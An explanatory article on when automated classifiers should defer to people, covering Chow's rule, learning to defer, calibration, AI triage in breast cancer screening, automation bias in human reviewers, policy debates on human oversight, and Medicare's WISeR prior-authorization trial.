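The classic way to place the two thresholds comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who in the 1950s studied machines for reading printed characters. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a correct answer 0, and a referral to a person d. The expected penalty is then the machine's chance of error if it decides a case and d if it refers the case, so the machine should decide only when its chance of error is at most d.

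With two categories, the rule gives both thresholds at once. With p again standing for the probability that a case has the condition, the machine should

- pass the case when p ≤ d,
- flag it when p ≥ 1 − d, and
- refer it otherwise.

If a referral is counted as 5% as bad as an error (d = 0.05), the machine passes cases with up to a 5% chance of having the condition, flags those with at least a 95% chance and refers the rest to people. Lowering d widens the range of cases referred. Once d reaches 0.5, the machine refers no cases, because the more likely of two answers has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

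The thresholds change when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The machine may then pass a case only when p × C_FN ≤ d, and flag it only when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ d. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 19 for a miss and still 0.05 for a referral. The upper threshold stays at 95%, but the lower one falls from 5% to about 0.26%, so a machine that clears patients alone can do so only when p is very low. Most of the additional referrals are cases that are very probably harmless.

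Measuring d is the hard part, because it has to include the reviewer's time, the delay and the chance that the reviewer is also wrong. An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers may never estimate d and may instead refer as many cases as they can handle. Its staffing then determines how much weight mistakes get relative to referrals, without anyone having decided what that weight should be.

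### Learning to defer

Chow's rule uses the same d for every referral, although some cases that confuse a machine also confuse people. Sending a blurred scan to a radiologist, for example, takes time and may not help. Learning to defer refines the rule by estimating the value of each referral. For a given case, let m be the machine's chance of error, h the person's chance of error, and c the cost of the person's time. The case goes to the person only when h + c < m.

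The invented scans below show the difference. The person's time on each scan counts as 1% of an error, and the person is wrong on 4% of these scans on average, so Chow's rule uses a d of 5%.

| Scan | Machine's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly normal | 1% | 1% | Machine | Machine |
| Blurred | 12% | 13% | Person | Machine |
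| Scar from old surgery | 4% | 0.5% | Machine | Person |
| Unusual implant | 12% | 1.5% | Person | Person |

Chow's rule sends the blurred scan to a person, who is no better than the machine at reading it, and leaves the machine the scan with the scar, which a person would nearly always read correctly. Learning to defer reverses both choices and lowers the expected number of errors on the four scans from 0.215 to 0.17.

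A developer can train the classifier together with the rule that decides which cases go to people. Training can then give less weight to the cases that people handle well and more to the others. The classifier's accuracy over all cases may fall while the combined accuracy of the classifier and people rises, so testing the classifier alone would be misleading.

To estimate h, the developer needs past cases that record both a person's answer and the correct one. Breast screening has many, because two radiologists read each scan and a biopsy or a later screening usually shows whether the patient had cancer. An insurer may have only one examiner's decision on each claim and no independent check of whether it was right. The estimate can also go out of date, since people may perform differently once the machine handles the easy cases.

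### Why the scores must be calibrated

Both rules compare a probability with a cost, so the probabilities have to be accurate. A calibrated machine is right in nine out of ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. To check this, evaluators group past cases by confidence and count the correct answers in each group.

Suppose a machine is right on only 92% of the cases where it reports 98% confidence. If d is 5%, the machine keeps these cases because its reported chance of error is 2%. The real chance is 8%, so a person should have reviewed them. An overconfident machine therefore makes its additional mistakes on cases that nobody checks. Under learning to defer, it also keeps cases that a person would be more likely to classify correctly. Underconfidence is less dangerous and easier to notice, because the machine refers too many cases and the reviewers' queue grows.

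An operator can correct the scores with recent labelled cases, but the correction may fail when the cases change. A new scanner can raise every score, and when a disease becomes more common, the same score indicates a higher risk.

Calibration is hardest to check at the low end of the scale, where a machine that clears patients has to be most reliable. If one cleared scan in 4,000 contains a cancer, a sample of 10,000 cleared scans will contain two or three cancers. A system that missed cancers twice as often would let through about five, but that difference could easily arise by chance. Showing that a machine is safe at this level takes hundreds of thousands of cases and a reliable way to find the cancers it missed.

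### When a weaker reader improves the result

Developers often choose thresholds by their results on stored cases, without using the probabilities. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, did this with scans from the German screening programme. They tried pairs of thresholds on one set of scans and looked for the pair that raised sensitivity most without lowering specificity. They then tested the chosen pair on 82,851 scans from two other screening sites. The software decided the cases with the lowest and highest scores, and the original radiologist's decision stood for the rest.

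| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Software on confident cases, radiologist on the rest | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The software alone did worse than the radiologist on both measures, but the two together did better than either alone. The software's AUC was 0.951 on all the scans and 0.982 on those it did not refer to the radiologist, so it was good at identifying the cases it could classify accurately. It correctly cleared 63% of all examinations. An organisation that rejects a classifier because its staff do better overall could therefore miss a useful division of labour.

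Leibig and colleagues simulated this gain by assuming that radiologists would make the same decisions on the referred scans as before, even though they would no longer see most of the normal scans in between. They counted only cancers that screening had found, leaving out those that both readers missed. They also compared the combination with one radiologist, while the German programme uses two and a consensus conference. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

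### Norway: scans that nobody reads

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study in which researchers ran software on 30,724 stored breast tomosynthesis examinations. Tomosynthesis builds a layered image from X-rays taken at several angles. The researchers estimated that using the software's score to decide which examinations people read could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

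Under the proposal, the software reads the scans first and sends only those it rates as high risk to a radiologist. Some scans would have no human reader, because keeping one of the usual two radiologists on every scan could save at most half the readings, which is less than the estimated saving. In the simplest arrangement that fits the estimate, radiologists would not read the lowest-scoring 70% of scans and would give the other 30% the usual two readings, although other splits could save the same amount.

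For 100,000 women, double reading takes 200,000 readings, of which the proposal would save about 140,000. If screening normally finds 600 cancers in that group, missing 2.7% means missing about 16. The programme would save roughly 8,600 readings for each missed cancer. Radiologists in Germany's PRAIM study spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan that the software had tagged as normal, according to Eisemann and colleagues. At that speed, the programme would save about 94 hours of reading per missed cancer, and more for tomosynthesis, which takes longer to read. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the programme uses the hours. A programme with a long waiting list might find more than 16 cancers by screening more women, but one that only cut costs would have no such gain to offset the missed cancers.

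If radiologists did not read the lowest-scoring 70% of scans, about one in 4,300 of those scans would contain a cancer that radiologists now find. That figure is an average, and scans just below the threshold are more likely to contain a cancer than those with the lowest scores. A programme choosing between leaving 60% and 70% unread should therefore look at the cancers in the additional 10%, where the risk is higher than the average.

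A much larger Norwegian study of standard mammograms gives a lower estimate of missed cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers found at screening, or 1.8%. At that rate, a programme would miss about 11 cancers per 100,000 women.

The same low-scoring group also contained 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%). Two radiologists had already read those scans and cleared the women, so leaving the scans unread would not have caused the misses. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reading them again would not help much either. Radiologists re-examined 46 interval cancers from the tomosynthesis screening, this time knowing where each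 cancer was. The software had given 19 of them low scores. In 12 of the 19, the radiologists still saw nothing that warranted a recall, and only one was an obvious miss. Seven of the 17 with the top score were obvious misses, so the cancers that a more careful reader might have caught were mostly in scans that people would still read.

Both Norwegian estimates come from stored scans. A randomised trial now planned for 150,000 women in the same national programme will compare double reading with software working alongside one or two radiologists, according to the trial record republished on the website Syfrah. This design is more cautious because, like MASAI's, it keeps at least one radiologist on every scan.

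### France: the machine checks after a person

In the Norwegian proposal, the machine assesses cases first and people see those it passes on. A French team studied the reverse order, in which a radiologist reads first. In France's screening programme, a second radiologist rereads the mammograms that the first has called normal or benign. The team asked whether software could recheck those mammograms and decide which ones needed the second reading. According to the study record on MedPath, they used mammograms taken at six radiology centres between 2015 and 2019.

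Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, reports that the software rated 76.6% of 55,589 mammograms from 42,419 women as low risk. Across all the scans, 183 additional recalls led to 12 cancer diagnoses, only one of them in the low-risk group. These recalls almost certainly came from the second radiologists. Murphy attributes them to the software, but it was examining stored scans and could not have recalled anyone.

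On that interpretation, second readings found one cancer in about 42,600 low-risk scans and 11 in the other 13,000. Concentrating on the smaller group looks like a good use of a radiologist's time, but 12 cancers are too few to be sure. The low-risk scans accounted for one of the 12, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 38%.

The 77% saving applies only to second readings. The first radiologist still reads every scan, so the programme would save a little under 39% of all its readings, roughly half the proportion in the Norwegian proposal. The benefit is that a person looks at every scan, and a cancer is missed without a second reading only if the first radiologist and the software both fail to detect it. This protection is weaker when the same faint cancers are hard for both to detect.

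Another French study will test the arrangement on new patients. According to the record on Syfrah, a scan in the experimental pathway gets no further human reading if the first radiologist calls it normal or benign and a program called MammoScreen then rates it negative or of low suspicion.

### Vara's certificate to clear scans alone

In September 2026, Vara received European certification for software that reports some mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. It was the first breast screening product to get such approval. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* lists the software as Class IIb, the second-highest of the European Union's risk classes for medical devices.

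The certificate allows the software to report examinations on its own only in organised population screening, and only when it classes them as clearly normal. Every other scan must go to at least one radiologist, so the software may not recall a woman on its own. The Next Web notes that the certificate excludes patients with symptoms and diagnostic work, where cancer is far more common and a "normal" result is riskier. The certificate does not oblige anyone to use the product. Whether a screening programme may do so depends on national guidelines, and Vara acknowledges that some do not yet permit it.

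Vara presents PRAIM, its largest published study, as part of the basis for the certificate. The Next Web objects that PRAIM tested a different use, in which radiologists still read the scans tagged as normal. It warns screening programmes to distinguish between the two uses, but does not conclude that the certificate is unsound.

PRAIM contains some indirect evidence on the certified use. Eisemann and colleagues repeated their analysis as if nobody had read the 56.7% of scans that the software had tagged as normal, counting any cancer that radiologists had found in those scans as missed. The detection rate was still 16.7% above the control group's, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read every scan, and recalls were 15.0% below the control group's. Detection changed little because only 45 of the study's 2,881 cancers were in scans tagged normal. To find those 45, radiologists had recalled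 3,067 women, or 68 for each cancer, compared with about seven in the study as a whole.

The count of 45 cancers may be too low. Researchers know about these cancers only because a radiologist spotted them, and a radiologist who sees a "normal" tag may look less carefully. The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal and 30 seconds for scans with no confident prediction. Scans tagged normal accounted for 1.2% of the cancers found where radiologists used the AI viewer, and 2.1% where neither radiologist used it. This gap is consistent with radiologists missing cancers in scans tagged normal, but chance or the way radiologists chose which scans to read with the viewer could also explain it.

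The reanalysis also assumed that two radiologists would still read the remaining scans, as they do in Germany now, though the certificate requires only one. PRAIM neither tested nor modelled a programme in which the machine clears the normal scans and only one radiologist reads the rest.

Vara's case for the certificate predates The Next Web's objection but addresses the question of evidence. Its press release, published by the investor VI Partners as *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), calls PRAIM "an important evidence base" but gives most of the credit to seven years of monitoring the software in everyday use. In its longer statement, Vara argues that any study describes performance at one time and under particular conditions, and that a programme needs to know how the system performs at its own sites. Vara's monitoring system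 is meant to return a site to full human reading if the site's results move outside set limits. The company does not expect programmes to adopt autonomous clearing "tomorrow", and says the certificate will allow broader prospective research.

That is a reasonable answer to the worry that good software will deteriorate, but the seven years of monitoring cover a period when the software was not approved to clear breast scans alone. The number of cancers that will go undetected when no radiologist reads the scans is still an estimate. A prospective study that followed the cleared women until their next screening would count the missed cancers directly.

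### Which answer to automate

Vara's software can close a case only by classifying it as normal. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch team's test of a broader approach on 41,469 stored mammograms. The software made the recall decision when its confidence was high, and two radiologists read only the remaining scans.

As with IDx-DR, further tests usually correct a wrong flag, but a wrong clearance leads to no further tests. The woman's cancer may go undetected until she develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, and by then it may be harder to treat.

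With insurance claims, whether the machine issues approvals or refusals affects who is harmed by its unnoticed errors, even if the classifier and its error rates are the same. If it approves clear claims and sends the rest to an examiner, the unnoticed errors are payments the insurer should not have made. Patients have no reason to complain about these, but the insurer loses money on each one, so it has a motive to audit its approvals, and it has the records to do so. If the machine instead issues refusals, the unnoticed errors harm patients. The insurer saves money on each wrongful refusal, at least until someone appeals, and has less reason to look for mistakes.

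Wrongly clearing a scan, like wrongly refusing a claim, harms someone outside the organisation. A patient whose claim is refused knows it and can challenge the decision, but a woman whose scan is wrongly cleared has no reason to ask for a second opinion. The screening programme therefore has to look for these mistakes itself.

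## What a human reviewer adds when the machine goes first

Many organisations respond to the risk of unnoticed errors by having a person review every case. The machine classifies first, and the reviewer sees its answer and accepts or changes it. This review can make the results less accurate, because reviewers sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one. When the machine is accurate, they have far more chances to do that than to catch an error.

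### When checking lowers the error rate

Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review removes e × c of the errors and adds (1 − e) × f new ones, so it helps only when

e × c > (1 − e) × f.

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of the errors and overturns 1% of the correct answers.

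| Machine's error rate | Errors removed | Errors added | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 0.95% | 3.95% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 0.98% | 2.18% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.995% | 1.3% |

The reviewer performs equally well in every row, but review reduces total errors when the machine's error rate is 10% and increases them when it is 2%. The break-even rate is f ÷ (c + f), or about 2.4%. At an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer who still caught 40% of the errors could overturn no more than one correct answer in 500 without increasing total errors.

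An organisation can test this without estimating all three numbers by checking what share of the reviewer's overrides are right. With two categories, review lowers the error rate only if more than half are right. In the 2% row, about 45% of overrides are right.

The inequality treats every error alike. If one kind is worse, the organisation can multiply each side by a weight for how serious its errors are. In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists made about 67 needless recalls for each cancer they found in scans that the software had tagged as normal. If every error counts the same, they made the classification worse. A programme that considers a missed cancer more than 67 times as bad as a needless recall would still want radiologists to read those scans, if they had time.

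Reviewers can correct more errors than they introduce if they have information the machine lacks. An insurance examiner might telephone a doctor about a missing record, and a moderator might recognise a local joke. A reviewer who has only the image the machine has already analysed can improve accuracy only by being right more often than the machine when the two disagree.

### How experts react to a wrong suggestion

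Researchers can measure c by giving reviewers wrong answers on purpose. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

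| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall, if 30% of suggestions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the published averages to the mix of right and wrong suggestions in the set of 40. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%. On these figures, the two less experienced groups did worse than that, and the very experienced group did only slightly better. They lost accuracy mostly by rejecting correct suggestions, which all three groups did about a fifth of the time. They would probably do so less often if they only had to choose between recalling a woman and clearing her, because BI-RADS has several categories and neighbouring ones are easy to confuse.

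Sánchez cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than a real product should be. The experiment also compared reading with correct suggestions to reading with wrong ones, rather than to reading without AI, so part of the gap may come from the correct suggestions helping readers.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British national screening programme read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with marks from a commercial software product on the images. The set included 14 cancers that the software had not marked. The median reader found 71% of these cancers when working alone and 39% with the software. The catch rate c therefore depends on when the reviewer sees the machine's answer, as well as on the reviewer's skill.

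The software's false alarms had a less harmful effect. On 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the software. Low suspicion scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a scan whose marks scored only 10 and 35 out of 100, where the number of readers who wrongly recommended recall fell from six to two. Taib and colleagues suggest that software makers should concentrate on avoiding misses, because readers can dismiss false marks. However, extra marks slowed reading, from a median of 25 seconds for cases with none to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. The experiment was small, two-thirds of the women had cancer, and every reader did the unaided round first.

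False alarms can mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of their ratings, down from 63% without the false mark. For very experienced readers, the share was 63% either way.

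AI support can still make readers more accurate on average. In an experiment described in RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They detected cancer more accurately with AI support, and eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the areas that contained lesions. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a system that is usually right can help on most cases and still lead readers to repeat its mistakes on the rest.

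AI advice can also correct and introduce similar numbers of errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. A common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and made a correct answer wrong in 38. On average, however, the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentage with the AI. Some of the 67 changes may reflect ordinary inconsistency, because no comparison group repeated the task without the AI.

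People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. The cadets followed incorrect advice at a rate of 3.9% and the public at 9.0%, but both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. Training reviewers only to distrust the machine could make them reject correct advice more often.

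### The pair against the better of the two

An organisation deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs to compare the reviewer and machine together with the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination beat people alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.23. These figures are Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

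The shortfall was slightly larger, at 0.27, for tasks such as classification, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. The result also depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people alone did better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI did better.

One set of experiments in the analysis illustrates the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time both at telling bird species apart and at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

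The overall shortfall has persisted with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons included the AI working alone, and in those, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the data may contain errors.

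These shortfalls may be somewhat overstated. Picking the better performer, person or machine, after seeing the scores favours whichever was lucky, particularly when the scores are close. Experiments that give both the same material also leave out any outside knowledge a reviewer would have at work. Even so, the two analyses cover almost entirely different studies, and in both, the combination performs worse on average than the better of person or machine alone. Only the 2024 analysis provides evidence that this loss occurs where the machine is more accurate than the person.

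The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so researchers have tested checking far more often than dividing the work.

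### Why reviewers miss the machine's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough independent checking. It can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong flag or to overlook something the machine failed to flag. Rosbach and colleagues estimated that the experts in their study gave a weight of 0.55 to their own estimates and 0.44 to the AI's. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether it was right or wrong.

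Part of the reason is that disagreeing takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Workers who had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections and missed more errors than those who only had to mark it. Workers who viewed AI favourably also missed more errors than sceptics did.

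The catch rate also depended on the kind of error. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. In one table the AI's figure was correct for a technical reason, and 79% of workers wrongly rejected it. Reviewers therefore catch careless mistakes more easily than difficult ones. If a better machine makes fewer careless mistakes, c will fall along with e, and review will lose value even faster than the table above suggests.

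Some evidence suggests that professionals are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did realistic tasks from their own field, perhaps because online workers have little reason to check carefully. The mammography experiments give reason not to rely on this, since their readers were specialists doing a version of their daily work.

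When errors are rare, reviewers are more likely to miss them, even if they don't trust the machine at all. The same happens in any search where people seldom find what they're looking for. Jeremy Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School, applied this to breast screening in remarks quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If 0.4% of women screened have cancer and software removes half the scans, the rate among the scans left for readers rises only to 0.8%. Cancer is still rare in those scans, so triage may do little to keep readers alert.

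A reviewer who checks 100 answers a day would see two errors a day from a machine with a 2% error rate, but one every ten days from a machine with a 0.1% rate. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that trust grows with each satisfactory result, while severe failures may be too rare to correct it. The experiments above can't measure this effect because their machines were wrong so often. Reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work than they did in the experiments.

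Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 7% of assessments, both with and without the countdown. But with the countdown, these wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it, and the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight. Extra time might therefore make such mistakes less serious without making them less common.

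Volume can have a similar effect even without time pressure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents and must repeatedly approve their next steps stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The paper also argues that long periods of supervision erode the skills it requires.

### The dispute over human oversight

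Laws and official policies often require a person to oversee an automated system. Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies end up legitimising flawed systems. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably catch the errors and biases the policies expect them to catch. In Green's view, the belief that they can gives agencies a false sense of security and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for harm.

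The inequality shows how this could happen. Suppose an agency uses a classifier that is wrong on 20% of cases, with the reviewer from the first table. The reviewer corrects 8 cases in every 100, but almost 13% of the final answers are still wrong. A classifier with a 2% error rate and no reviewer would make less than a sixth as many mistakes. Removing the reviewer but keeping the bad classifier would bring the error rate back up to 20%. Review is most useful when the classifier is bad, so its apparent success can be a reason to replace the classifier. Green's evidence is about typical oversight and does not rule out that a better design could work.

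In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". They trace it to robotics, where a person receives information from a machine and sends instructions back, completing the loop. Deployed decision systems usually lack that return path, so the phrase doesn't establish what the person sees or can change, and companies can use it the way others use vague environmental claims. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the person has and what evidence supports it.

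That is a sensible test, but the paper infers too much from the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues when it says that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The analysis found that a person can make the result worse than a strong AI would achieve alone. The pair can still do better than people did without AI, as it did with the hotel reviews.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human review can work in policing when the system is a narrow classifier, which produces a score or category with a known error rate. The officer can consider whether the result makes sense given other facts, without redoing the machine's calculation. A general-purpose model may instead write the whole analysis. To find an error in it, the officer must work out the correct analysis independently, which takes the time that the model was supposed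 to save. Relins and Birks conclude that, for such work, the promised productivity and meaningful oversight are incompatible.

The argument is strongest for free-text summaries and assessments. It is weaker when a language model chooses from fixed categories, because an organisation can still measure e, c and f using labelled cases. Relins and Birks would treat that system as general-purpose too, since they classify systems by the underlying model. Checking can also be quicker than doing the work. If a model approves a claim and points to the test result that satisfies the insurer's rule, an examiner can check that result in seconds. But if the model refuses a claim because it found no such result, the examiner has to search the file to know whether it missed one. The model's fluent reasons may also persuade the examiner without being the real basis for its answer.

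The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a more hopeful position in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It rejects the assumptions that combining people and machines naturally improves results, and that a reviewer can make up for a defective system. It then adopts four conditions for effective oversight:

- The system gives the reviewer a way to intervene and override it.
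- The reviewer has the information needed to evaluate its answer.
- The reviewer has real authority to disagree.
- The reviewer intends to do what the oversight is for, such as protecting the people affected.

An experiment cited by the EDPS shows why the last condition matters. Researchers from the European Commission's research centre studied 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from a biased AI and some from a fairer one. They were no more inclined to follow the fairer AI's recommendations than the biased one's, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, so even a careful reviewer with plenty of time may approve the wrong outcome.

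The four conditions barely cover how often reviewers change correct answers to wrong ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a multidisciplinary research seminar, addresses this by requiring oversight to reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI. By that definition, a reviewer who raises the error rate isn't providing effective oversight, even with full authority and good intentions.

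### Remedies

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the machine's answer is a popular way to keep them from anchoring on it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed the wrong recommendation in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they judged first, they abandoned a correct reading for the wrong recommendation in 33.9%. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane nevertheless calls reading first "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring. His experiment gives that advice little support, at least where readers can freely change their first answer, though it involved few readers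 and far more AI errors than real screening would.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer should help more if their first judgment counts. An organisation could record that judgment permanently and send any disagreement with the machine to a second person. In the British experiment, readers working alone found 71% of the cancers the software missed, and a permanent record would preserve those findings until someone settled the disagreement. That person could still reject a correct finding, as the arbitrators in the London study of Google's system often did. The arrangement also saves no reading time, because someone must assess every case from scratch.

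Explanations have mixed results. In Pesapane's experiment, heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut both error rates to about 17–18%, but the heatmap session came last, so practice may have contributed. The EDPS cites a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which simple explanations attached to wrong recommendations made the choices less accurate. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations or from displaying the AI's confidence.

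An organisation can make errors less rare for the reviewer by seeding the queue with cases whose answers it knows are wrong and recording whether the reviewer catches them. Airport security uses a version of this called Threat Image Projection, in which software adds fictional threats to X-ray images of bags and immediately shows screeners whether they found them. The EDPS recommends the idea for keeping reviewers alert. Seeding errors also provides an estimate of c. If a reviewer catches 40 of 100 seeded errors, c is probably between 31% and 50%. To estimate f, the organisation can add cases where it knows the machine was right, but it will need more of them, because a reviewer who wrongly overturns 1% would do so only about ten times in 1,000 cases.

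The seeded errors must resemble the machine's real ones, because the catch rate depends on the type of error. In Beck and colleagues' study, seeding wrong digits would have given a catch rate of 82%, while seeding errors that tested the reporting rules would have given 31%. The organisation also has to remove the seeded answers before they affect anyone.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses review of AI-written software, recommends tracking how many deliberately planted errors the reviewer catches over time, and comparing the reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. A reviewer who never disagrees with a machine that is known to make errors isn't really reviewing. The EDPS mentions that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that rates the risk of domestic violence, 95% of the time, but that figure alone can't show whether they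 were too trusting. An override rate that matches the error rate isn't enough either, because a reviewer who overturned 2% of answers at random would match a 2% error rate and catch almost none of the errors.

Smaller queues give reviewers more time for each case, but the choice of cases matters more. Suppose a machine makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and 120 of them are among the 1,000 cases it is least sure about. If the reviewer from the first table checks everything, they correct 80 errors and introduce 98, leaving 218. If they check only the 1,000 uncertain cases, they correct 48 errors and introduce about nine, leaving 161. They also have ten times as long for each case. This works only if the machine's confidence is a good guide to its errors, and nobody would catch the 80 errors in the other 9,000 cases.

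Organisations can also change how easy it is to disagree with the machine. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, making people enter a replacement figure reduced both wrongful overrides and useful corrections, and left overall accuracy about the same or slightly higher. More than half of the machine's answers that the researchers scored were wrong, so there were many useful corrections to make. With an accurate machine, requiring a little extra effort before an override could be worthwhile, because it would mostly prevent new errors. Sceptical reviewers were more accurate in the experiment but also rejected more correct answers, so choosing them could reduce accuracy with a better machine. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference.

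An organisation could also require two reviewers to agree independently before changing the machine's answer. If each catches 40% of errors and wrongly overturns 1% of correct answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 16% of errors and overturn 0.01% of correct answers. With a machine that is wrong 2% of the time, this lowers the error rate to about 1.7%, whereas a single reviewer would raise it to 2.2%. In practice the same difficult cases will mislead both reviewers, so the gain would be smaller. The organisation would also pay for two reviews of every case to remove at most one error in six.

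## Required human sign-off and the incentives around it

Careful review costs money, and some organisations earn more when their reviewers agree with the machine. Requiring a person to sign every decision solves neither problem. A trial in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, shows how such a requirement works under these financial incentives. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and should run until the end of 2031. Think Global Health reports that it involves about 6.4 million people.

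Traditional Medicare had rarely used prior authorization, in which doctors must get approval before treating a patient. WISeR extends it to 13 services, according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose services it considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections in the spine, electrical nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for arthritis and, in some states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Emergency care is exempt.

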